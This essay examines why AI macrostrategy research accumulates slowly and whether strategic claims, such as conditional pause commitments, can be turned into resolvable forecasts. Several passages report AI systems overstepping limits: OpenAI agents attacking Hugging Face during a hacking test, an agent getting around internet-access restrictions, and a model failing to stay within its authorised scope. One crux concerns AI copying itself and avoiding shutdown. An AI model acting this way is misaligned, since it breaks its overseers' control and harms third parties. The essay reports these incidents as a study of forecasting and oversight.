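Strategists also learned from crises that stopped short of nuclear war. Jervis (1979), in *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, reviewed a "third wave" of research that had collected evidence on when and how deterrence fails. The research suggested that earlier theorists had exaggerated the importance of commitment and paid too little attention to how much each side cared about the issue itself. Jervis thought the error had done harm. Leaders who believed that a defeat anywhere would affect their position everywhere placed too much value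 on winning minor disputes, which he considered a large part of the explanation for American policy in Vietnam.

Strategists had thus corrected an important claim, and later scholars kept building on the theory. Knopf (2008), in *The Fourth Wave in Deterrence Theory*, found further research on deterring terrorists and "rogue states". But the central dispute, over whether nuclear deterrence works, is still open. Ward Wilson, a critic of deterrence, calls the field "mostly conjectural" and argues that the little clear evidence available contradicts the claim that it works. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* remarks that few analysts are comfortable with the puzzles and contradictions of nuclear weapons.

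This case partly supports the thesis that missing feedback keeps research from accumulating. Without outcomes to check against, strategists could still improve their reasoning and discard bad historical examples, but they couldn't settle whether the main claim was true. They also had an advantage over AI macrostrategy researchers, because the Berlin blockade and the Korean War at least resembled the events the strategists worried about.

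### Psychology's weak tests

Meehl's (1978) *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* argues that work in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as the study of personality and social behaviour, had not accumulated quickly. Psychologists can run an experiment and have the result within weeks, so if Meehl is right, data alone is not enough for research to accumulate quickly. In his account, psychologists get excited about a theory, apply it to everything, run into inconsistent results, make excuses for them, and finally lose interest, and hardly anyone ever declares the theory false.

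When Meehl was a student, around 1940, the journals were full of articles on "level of aspiration", or how much people demand of themselves. By the 1970s some textbooks didn't mention it, though nobody had refuted it. He also quotes a review of 196 papers from the 1960s on the "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. The reviewer still couldn't say, after the field's ten years of research, whether groups in real life do this.

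Meehl listed 20 reasons why human psychology is hard to study, but he partly blamed statistical tests. Psychologists typically predicted that one group would score higher than another, then checked whether the difference was bigger than chance would explain. Meehl pointed out that two groups are almost never exactly equal on anything, so with enough participants a researcher will nearly always find a difference. Even a worthless theory will predict the direction of that difference correctly half the time.

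A worthless theory passes a test of this kind half the time, so passing one test can favour a theory by 2 to 1 at most. If a worthless theory faces ten such tests, it will pass at least seven about 17% of the time. Meehl complained that reviewers who saw seven successes and three failures would call the theory rather well supported.

He compared this to a theory of the weather. Nobody is impressed if the theory correctly predicts rain at some point in April, but people will take it seriously if it correctly names all seven days in April on which it will rain. Someone who knew only that there would be seven rainy days, and guessed at random, would have about one chance in two million of picking the right ones.

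Psychologists, like AI forecasters, can blame a failed prediction on a side assumption. A psychologist who wants to know how social fear affects eyesight has to frighten people and measure their shyness with a questionnaire. If the expected effect doesn't appear, perhaps the theory is wrong, the questionnaire was bad, or nobody was frightened. Meehl thought physicists had less trouble with this because the theory of how their instruments work is usually part of the same well-tested physics.

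Meehl's evidence was mostly examples and personal impressions. Meehl (1990) repeated the complaint but allowed for "certain striking exceptions". Part of his forecast has also held up badly. In 1978 he expected attachment theory and cognitive dissonance theory to fade away, as research on level of aspiration had, but psychologists still work on both nearly fifty years later.

A defender of the causal thesis can reply that psychologists had data but not much feedback, because weak tests reveal little about whether a theory is right. This seems correct, and it changes the remedy that follows from the thesis. Macrostrategy researchers could score hundreds of forecasts and still learn as little as Meehl's colleagues did if rival views of AI led to nearly the same forecasts.

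### Mathematics and philosophy

Mathematicians can correct and build on each other's work without feedback from events. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Eleven years later Percy Heawood found a gap in it. Heawood used the sound part of Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken developed the method further and used a computer to prove that four are enough.

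Philosophers also depend on arguments, but they rarely settle questions with them. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that philosophers have converged much less on the big questions of their field than scientists have on theirs. Mathematicians accept a proof because they already agree on its starting assumptions, while a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject one of the premises. Chalmers considers distance from data as one explanation, along with the limits of human psychology and disputes that turn out to be about words.

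Philosophy also loses credit for its successes. Physics and psychology both grew out of it, and people stopped calling them philosophy once researchers had better methods for studying them. Macrostrategy may look worse than it is for the same reason. When someone finds good data on chip supply or algorithmic progress, people start calling the work economics or forecasting, and only the questions that nobody can test are still called macrostrategy.

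For macrostrategy, philosophy is the closer comparison, since its disputes are also mostly about premises.

### Climate models that nobody had scored

Climate researchers have to wait decades to learn whether a projection was right. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues reported that others had checked a few individual models but nobody had reviewed the old projections systematically. They compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the warming observed by 2017. Ten agreed with observations once the uncertainties were taken into account. Of the rest, four projected too much warming and three too little.

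A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because the modeller misjudged how much people would pollute. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by looking at *forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. They divided each change in temperature (ΔT) by the change in forcing (ΔF) and multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

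implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Suppose a model projected 1°C of warming from a forcing of 2 watts per square metre, but the forcing was only 1.5 and the planet warmed by 0.75°C. The projection was a third too high because the modeller overestimated pollution. The physics was right, since both pairs of numbers imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling of CO2. When compared by warming per doubling, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

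The exercise also showed that some projections were accurate partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time it takes to warm the oceans, which made them too sensitive, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls Sawyer's 1972 projection the most accurate of the early ones, but describes its accuracy as "somewhat fortuitous".

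Later models had made nearly all of these old ones obsolete long before this review. So systematic scoring can't have made climate research accumulate, though it did give people a better reason to trust the results. Modellers could already test their physics in other ways, for example by running a model on past decades and comparing the result with the records. This test is weaker than a real forecast, because modellers sometimes adjust a model to fit the same records, but they could run it at any time. Other researchers later built on the scores. *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a figure from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, reuses the comparison with temperatures up to 2020.

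Research can therefore accumulate even when outcomes are slow to arrive, if researchers can test the parts of a theory separately. Climate researchers could do this largely because they already had well-established physics. AI macrostrategy researchers can test some of their assumptions about computing power and algorithms, but have nothing as reliable for predicting how governments and companies will behave.

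### Comparing questions within macrostrategy

Comparing questions within one field is fairer than comparing fields, because the researchers, funders and publishing habits are mostly the same. Some of the evidence fits the missing-feedback explanation. When data on algorithmic progress arrived, people could see how far off Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate had been, and later forecasters used better numbers. But nobody could observe whether early investment in AI had reduced the compute overhang, and people kept defending different versions of that argument.

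But algorithmic progress is also much easier to define than the benefit of reducing an overhang. The debate over how well research labour can replace computing power helps to separate the effect of precise definitions from the effect of feedback. Researchers stated the question precisely and narrowed it considerably, although no outcome has settled it. The AI Futures Project also corrected its timeline model well before the forecast dates, mainly because a critic and its own staff found faults. Some of the progress that the thesis would credit to outcomes may therefore come from stating claims precisely enough to be criticised.

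The best evidence on whether adding feedback helps comes from outside macrostrategy. In the Good Judgment Project, organisers used scores to find the best forecasters, but the forecasters got no significant benefit from seeing their scores for a year.

### Scarce ideas and a moving target

One rival explanation is that researchers have already found the easy ideas. Max Daniel thought in 2020 that this was largely true, and the major new insights people suggested to him usually had older sources. For example, one person suggested *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's 2016 book about an economy of uploaded minds, and another replied that its biggest ideas were already in an essay Hanson wrote in 1994.

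This would explain why new ideas are rare, but not why old ones survive without anyone confirming or rejecting them. Anatomists seldom discover a new organ, but people still regard anatomy as a field that accumulates knowledge.

Another possibility is that AI changes faster than researchers can study it. METR's trial, in which early-2025 tools slowed programmers down, may have been sound, but by August 2026 nobody could use it to judge how useful current tools were.

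A field with this problem can be productive without accumulating much. Suppose researchers produce *a* useful results each year, and a share *d* of all their results goes out of date each year. The number of results that are still useful eventually levels off at

K = a/d

If researchers produce ten new results a year, the number still current levels off at 100 if a tenth go out of date each year, and at 20 if half do. Better feedback might help researchers produce more good results, but it would not change how quickly those results go out of date.

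Rapid change in AI also makes feedback less useful. By the time an outcome shows that a claim about one generation of AI was wrong, people may care only about the next generation and may not know whether the lesson applies to it.

### People, institutes and private documents

Only a few dozen people may work on AI macrostrategy full time. If 40 researchers split evenly across 20 topics, each has just one colleague who knows the topic well enough to check the details. Researchers in a field this small will have trouble correcting each other's mistakes even when the evidence is good.

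Many macrostrategy researchers may also lack training. One participant in the 2020 discussion guessed, without checking, that they had substantially less training and experience than researchers in most comparable academic fields. Daniel said that people he mentored regularly brought him questions that were really about statistics, and that he could neither answer them nor think of anyone nearby who could. He found this embarrassing because so many people in the community admire Bayes's rule.

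It isn't obvious what the right training would be. In 2017 the person who handled recruitment at the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that the field's scarcest skill was turning huge, vague questions into ones that other people could study. He could recognise when someone had done this well but didn't know how they did it, and the only good sign that someone had the skill was past success with it. One reader doubted that the skill would be enough, arguing that if ten clever people theorised about the medical establishment, someone with years of experience there could refute most of their theories in minutes. The reader proposed spending time inside the institutions that matter, where people learn from seeing what works.

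Researchers have since lost two of the places where they could train. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good, closed in 2025. The closures came too late to explain a shortage of major insights between 2015 and 2020. They may have worsened the shortage since then, but the effect is hard to measure when former staff continue the same work elsewhere.

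Much of what researchers do know stays in private documents. Daniel thought people sometimes had good reasons for this, but often worried too much about spreading dangerous ideas or looking bad because of a rough draft. He wanted a place where it was normal to publish unfinished work, and a central index so that others could find it. A private argument may influence decisions through the few people who have read it, but outsiders can't criticise it, and nobody can later check whether it was right.

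### Values and reluctance to criticise

People with different values may not agree on what counts as progress. One person who replied to Daniel gave a separate list of insights that mattered for their own values, including reducing the influence of malevolent people and developing strategies for peaceful bargaining. Someone with other priorities might accept every factual claim on this list and still not count any of it as a major insight, and more accurate forecasts wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

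Researchers may also hesitate to criticise people who can affect their careers. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising how people study existential risk. They said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the people they criticised would be upset. Both were parties to a bitter dispute, so their account shows that the pressure exists but not how common it is. In a field with few funders and employers, even modest pressure could suppress a lot of criticism.

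Missing feedback may partly explain this deference. When events don't show who was right, people have to rely on reputation, which makes it risky to annoy anyone with a good one. Daniel noticed something similar in hiring. He heard people call a candidate "promising" or "impressive" much more often than good at some particular thing, and he wanted employers to pay more attention to what candidates had achieved. He admitted that he had benefited from seeming smart without having achieved much.

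### Daniel's division of labour

Daniel's own solution depends very little on outcomes. He thought that early progress had come from individuals who each had one striking idea, and that this no longer worked well. In mature sciences, thousands of specialists each answer a small question, and together they reach conclusions that none of them could have reached alone. He argued that macrostrategy researchers should specialise more, learn proper methods and perhaps set up double-blind review.

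He also wanted them to ask narrower questions. He would rather have ten thorough answers to different parts of a big practical question than ten quick answers to the whole question, even if eight of the thorough ones turned out to be useless. Other people could build on the remaining two, whereas an eleventh quick answer would add little to the first ten.

Daniel's example was a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner on economic growth and existential risk. Commenters asked how much it should change their overall view of whether faster growth is good. Daniel thought this was the wrong question to ask of one paper. The paper modelled one part of the problem very well, and he would expect to learn a lot from 10 to 100 papers like it. The benefits of research can also be hard to foresee. Economic historians who collected data on past growth presumably didn't expect people to use it in arguments about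 AI takeoff.

Daniel said he was writing off the top of his head and that others he respected disagreed. Psychology is the most serious problem for his proposal, because psychologists had specialists, peer review and thousands of narrow studies, and Meehl still thought their theories went in and out of fashion without adding much lasting knowledge. A division of labour helps only if the specialists' tests are strong enough to show when an answer is wrong.

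The risk of error also grows when people put the answers back together. If a recommendation depends on ten findings, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Somebody has to check the combined conclusion as well as its parts, and outcomes would be most useful for checking the combined conclusion.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes would remain even if feedback improved. Better feedback wouldn't create more easy ideas, reopen an institute or make people share the same values. Other causes make the lack of feedback worse or partly result from it. The lack of trained researchers, for example, may partly result from it, since it is hard to learn a skill when nothing shows you whether you are doing it well.

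| Possible cause | Relation to missing outcome feedback | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ideas already taken | Independent | New ideas become rarer, but researchers still refine and retire old ones |
| Fast-changing subject | Makes it worse | Findings about AI systems stop being useful much sooner than findings about governments |
| Few researchers with little training | Partly an effect | Topics with more specialists progress faster, even before any outcomes arrive |
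| Closure of institutes | Independent | Progress slows after 2020 on the topics they studied but not on others |
| Private documents | Makes it worse | Authors correct their claims soon after publishing them |
| Disagreement about values | Independent | Disputes continue among people who make the same forecasts |
| Reluctance to criticise | Possibly an effect | Anonymous reviewers report serious faults that named reviewers leave out |

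If missing outcomes are the main cause, researchers should mostly have dropped or narrowed the claims whose outcomes became known, and left the rest alone. One could check this by listing a few hundred macrostrategy claims from 2015 to 2020 and recording whether the outcome became known, whether anyone criticised the claim in public, and what became of it. The most informative claims would be those that critics attacked in detail before any outcome was known. If researchers dropped or revised these about as often as the claims that events contradicted, criticism could often correct claims even when outcomes are missing.

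The comparison would still be imperfect, because critics choose which claims to attack. A funder could get better evidence by paying for anonymous expert review of a random half of new macrostrategy papers. If authors then corrected the reviewed papers more often than the rest, and other researchers built on them more, that would show the field had been missing expert review as well as outcomes.

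## Can strategic claims be turned into predictions that resolve?

Researchers can turn many strategic claims into predictions that resolve within a few years, but the answers usually settle only a small part of the dispute. When people with opposite views on extinction from AI spent two months looking for questions whose answers would bring their views closer, one of the best they found would close about 5% of the gap. Unless people also say beforehand what each answer would mean, they argue about it afterwards, as they now do about Anthropic's promise to pause.

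### From a claim to a set of predictions

The procedure starts with a claim precise enough for somebody to disagree with. Its supporters list what should happen by particular dates if the claim is true, then keep only the predictions their rivals disagree with. They write criteria that let a third party judge each prediction. Before any results come in, both sides record their probabilities and how much each outcome would change their minds. Christiano did nearly all of this for the Mathematical Olympiad.

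One strategic claim is that voluntary conditional commitments will make AI developers pause when their safeguards fall short. A company making such a commitment says that if its AI gains some dangerous ability, it will not go further until certain protections are in place. Anthropic published a set of these commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

People meant different things by the claim. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He says a commitment can do that without being ironclad, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. But according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. If the policy works as Karnofsky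 hoped, the safeguards are ready and nobody has to pause, so a year without pauses is weak evidence of whether companies would pause if they had to.

In September 2023, a believer might have thought that companies would keep such commitments even when this was hard, while a sceptic might have thought they would do so only while it was easy. The probabilities in the table are invented, but they show how the two could have stated their predictions before the results were known.

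| Prediction | Believer | Sceptic | If yes, the odds shift by | If no, the odds shift by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt similar policies by the end of 2024 | 90% | 80% | 1.1 to 1 for the believer | 2 to 1 for the sceptic |
| Anthropic adds stricter safeguards when a model may have reached the next threshold | 90% | 80% | 1.1 to 1 for the believer | 2 to 1 for the sceptic |
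| In September 2026 Anthropic still promises to pause whatever its rivals do | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 for the believer | 3 to 1 for the sceptic |
| By the end of September 2026 a developer with such a policy pauses because its safeguards fall short | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 for the believer | 2 to 1 for the sceptic |

The first two predictions came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. Neither result should change many minds, because the sceptic also expected companies to take steps that required little sacrifice.

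The last prediction still needs criteria for how long a pause must last, whether stopping one kind of training is enough, and whether the policy itself has to be the reason for the pause. Some of this will always need judgment. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council", a group that would decide questions for which no official source exists. A council is a good idea here because the companies are the main source of information about their own pauses and have an interest in how people judge them.

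### Anthropic drops its promise

Anthropic's original policy said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage and reports that the company removed this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The third prediction in the table therefore resolves to no.

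In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay if it clearly leads the field and can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also promises to delay if all its closest competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. But it makes no such promise for a close race against less careful companies, the situation that worries many people most.

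Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses and others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". If so, it withdrew its promise before it had to pause, and we learn only that the promise didn't last long enough for a real test.

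Anthropic (2026) also graded the reasoning behind its original policy. It counts better filters against chemical and biological weapons as a success, along with laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It had also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and developers release more powerful models before such studies finish.

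An if-then commitment needs resolution criteria as much as a forecast does. Without a way to tell whether the "if" has happened, nobody can be sure whether a company has kept its commitment.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that he always expected fundamental changes, and that his own writing had suggested escape clauses for when a less careful rival gets close. The commenter objects that if leaders can rewrite a commitment whenever they think pausing is unwise, the commitment really depends on their opinion, and nobody had written that down.

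They also learned opposite lessons. Karnofsky concludes there was far less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped, and thinks this counts even more strongly against campaigns for an immediate pause. The commenter thinks safety advocates should have asked governments for direct limits on AI from the start, instead of putting most of their effort into tests and conditional commitments. Another participant wrote that the critic's view had "aged better than mine" and planned to explain why, a kind of public retraction that is rare in macrostrategy.

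If the policy's designers had written in 2023 that the promise had, say, a 50% chance of surviving three years, readers could now see that they had expected major changes. If they had written 95%, it would be harder to describe the change as part of the plan. Neither forecast would have settled the political argument.

### Did the pauses of 2026 vindicate the idea?

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, it and OpenAI both paused some training. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*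 on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered all other training of OpenAI's most capable models, and any testing or use in which the models could operate tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

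The believer can say that companies with conditional policies found their safeguards inadequate and stopped, as the claim predicted. The best example may be from early August, when Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest risk level in its policy, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. That looks very much like a company carrying out an if-then commitment.

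The sceptic can reply that the longer pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and that a company whose AI has just attacked another business has plenty of reasons to pause even without a policy. Anthropic paused after dropping its promise, so the promise can't have caused the pause. Most of the pauses were also short and partial.

With the invented probabilities, the two easy predictions together favour the believer by 1.125², or about 1.3 to 1, and the withdrawn promise favours the sceptic by 3 to 1. The final odds are about 1.3 to 1 for the believer if the pauses count, and almost 5 to 1 for the sceptic if they don't. This treats the four results as independent, which is generous. So two people who agree on every fact could reach opposite conclusions because they never agreed on what "pause" and "because" meant.

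Stricter wording would have helped. The prediction could have counted a pause only if a developer stopped all training of its most capable model for at least 14 days because a test named in its policy showed that the required safeguards were missing. The August pauses would probably not have counted under this wording, though they would have under a looser one that included any halt in training. Even the stricter wording would leave open whether the policy had caused the pause.

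The pauses are better evidence about whether a leading AI company can slow down alone. In February, the heads of two such companies suggested that none of them could. OpenAI and Anthropic then both stopped some of their work for weeks, though no law forced them to. This shows that each could sustain such a pause for at least two weeks, but not that either could sustain one for a year.

### Conditional trees

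The people in this example chose their own predictions. A more systematic method is to ask many experts what would change their minds and then measure by how much.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried this from May 2022 to October 2023. For *Conditional Trees*, they interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then to name events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change that estimate. Each person could then add events that would matter if an earlier one had happened, which produced a branching tree.

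The team turned the answers into 75 questions with detailed resolution criteria. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will take basic powers away from large numbers of people. It resolves to yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or prevent 5% of voting-age adults from taking part in a national election.

Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what they would think about extinction if it did or did not happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is how much a person expects to change their mind on learning the answer. A question has little value if the event would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen, or if the event is likely but wouldn't change the person's mind.

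The study compared 13 of its questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the study's were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, had 6.3% of the value of learning whether AI will cause extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

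These numbers come from eight people making very difficult judgments, often quickly. They measure how much people *expect* to change their minds, and Tetlock's experts showed how unreliable such expectations can be. McCaslin and colleagues want to check, starting in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would. The comparison is also a little unfair to the platforms, which choose questions because people care about the answers, not because the answers are informative about extinction.

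Still, the finding is useful to macrostrategy researchers because it suggests that the most frequently forecast questions provide little information about the claims these researchers debate.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the same institute also had 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the concerned group were all experts on the subject, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read background material, talked on video calls, debated online and proposed *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change at least one side's view. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

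The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change was unrelated to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

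The sceptics and the concerned group could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if such a system appeared, because they wanted real demonstrations rather than theoretical arguments, and the concerned group would worry less if none did. Learning the answer would reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

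Individual participants had cruxes that were more informative to them than this one was to both sides. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how informative such a crux typically was. Someone starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe and thinks a certain event is 20% likely. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The estimates have to average out to the original one:

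0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If the person expects their estimate to end up higher or lower on average, they should change it now. Measured by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, this answer is worth about 5% as much as knowing for certain whether a catastrophe will happen. Most of the time, the person learns that the event didn't happen and changes their estimate by less than five percentage points.

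The two groups mostly cared about different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about whether researchers could make AI share human goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that try to gain power. Popular topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy were weak cruxes for both. So evidence that reassures one side may not change the other's view.

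The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less over longer periods. When asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, and no question that resolves by 2030 can test very well which of those dates is more accurate.

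One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether others in the group would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume their peers had learned something important. But it also means that people can appear to have independent views while waiting for each other to change their minds.

The sample was small, and the institute's funder, Open Philanthropy, had referred some of the concerned participants. But people in other fields also find it hard to change their opponents' minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in this last group thought they had learned when each side's theory holds, which may be more useful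 than changing someone's mind.

Rivals can also compare their reasoning as well as their conclusions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's breakdown of a problem. If the answer still differs from theirs, comparing the two sets of probabilities shows which step is responsible. If someone can't use the breakdown at all, the two people disagree about what matters, which a longer list of cruxes would reveal less clearly.

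### AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI 2027* appeared in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by its well-known opponents Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025 people from both sides spent two days at a workshop at CSET, a Washington think tank, looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

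*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists points on which the two sides agreed. Both thought AI might match the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both thought "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do at least as well as they can, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed on several policies, including independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

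This agreement makes many obvious tests useless. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzles whose rules an AI has to work out for itself. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in its standard set-up, and 99.9% with extra features that OpenAI had designed. The best score six months earlier had been below 1%. But both sides had said that AI might master this benchmark by 2027 or 2028, so the improvement does little to show which of them is right.

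The two sides disagree about what benchmark scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think the benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other side agrees that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but thinks it is smaller, and considers some research benchmarks important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

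The essay in Asterisk names an event that would separate the two views. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They had also written elsewhere that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively. But a ten-year test is not much help to a government now, and by the time strong AGI exists it may be too late to act on the result. The two sides therefore agreed to work on measures that would distinguish sooner between the futures they expect.

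A reader suggested testing whether an AI could learn to arrange a complicated trip from ten examples rather than 10,000. Success would count against the view that AI needs long experience in the real world. The reader also suggested looking at what happens if AI does 60–70% of the tasks in AI research while people still supply the creative ideas. *AI 2027* could state beforehand how much it expects research to speed up in that case. Other researchers have proposed tracking how often AI mistakes escape human review, and whether AI helps safety teams as much as it helps others.

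*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., May 2026), which has Narayanan among its 18 authors, proposes testing AI on less artificial tasks. It argues that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI does in practice, because they favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. None of the *AI 2027* authors took part, so this is not yet the shared test that the two sides had promised. For that, each side would have to predict the result.

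### Why a conditional forecast doesn't show what an action would do

Forecasts can also compare policies. At a workshop organised by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, professional forecasters and experts considered four scenarios for the world in 2030 and tried to identify the most effective policies. Forecasters can estimate how likely a disaster is if a government adopts a policy and how likely it is otherwise, but the difference between the two estimates is not the effect of the policy.

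To see why, suppose next year's AI systems have a 50% chance of being alarming and a 50% chance of being tame. Developers pause in 80% of the alarming cases but only 20% of the tame ones. Suppose also that a pause always reduces the chance of a serious accident by a quarter.

| | Accident if developers pause | Accident if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming systems | 30% | 40% |
| Tame systems | 6% | 8% |
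| A correct conditional forecast | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| What would happen if someone decided by coin toss | 18% | 24% |

If developers pause, the systems are probably alarming, so the chance of an accident is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 6%, or 25.2%. If they don't pause, the chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 8%, or 14.4%. Someone who reads these correct forecasts as advice will conclude that pausing makes accidents much more likely, even though it makes them less likely whether or not the systems are alarming. How alarming the systems are is a *confounder*, because it affects both whether developers pause and whether an accident happens.

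One solution to confounding is to ask separate questions for alarming and tame systems, but this works only if people can identify and define the confounders. Another is to decide a few cases at random and ask for forecasts about those. A funder could do this with small grants, since a lottery among good applicants is fairly harmless, but a government is unlikely to choose its AI policy this way.

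Cruxes don't have this problem, as long as people use them only as evidence. For example, if METR found that AI can avoid shutdown, that would be a reason to worry more, but stopping METR from running the tests would not make anyone safer.

### Would resolvable questions crowd out important ones?

The main objection to this approach is that people will work on whatever they can score. Questions about a date, a benchmark or a company's revenue are easy to define precisely, while "Will this policy make the future better?" is not. A researcher who wants a good forecasting record may therefore avoid the more important question. Funders who reward scores would make this worse.

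The evidence gives the objection considerable support. The popular forecasting questions in the study by McCaslin and colleagues had almost no bearing on extinction. Only 7% of the platforms' AI questions were about harm caused by AI, compared with 20% of the questions from the interviews. If the best shared crux removes only 5% of a disagreement, the rest still depends on arguments and judgment.

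But the same study suggests that people can get far more information from the same number of forecasts if they choose questions for how much they reveal. The procedure also starts with the strategic claim and works towards the prediction, so anyone can ask how the two connect. A researcher who forecasts AI revenue isn't testing a strategy unless they can say which priority would change if revenue doubled.

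This reply works only if people keep track of what their predictions leave out. In the pause example, the list of predictions should include a note that none of them tests whether pausing is good. Otherwise, readers may take a good score on the predictions as support for the whole strategy.

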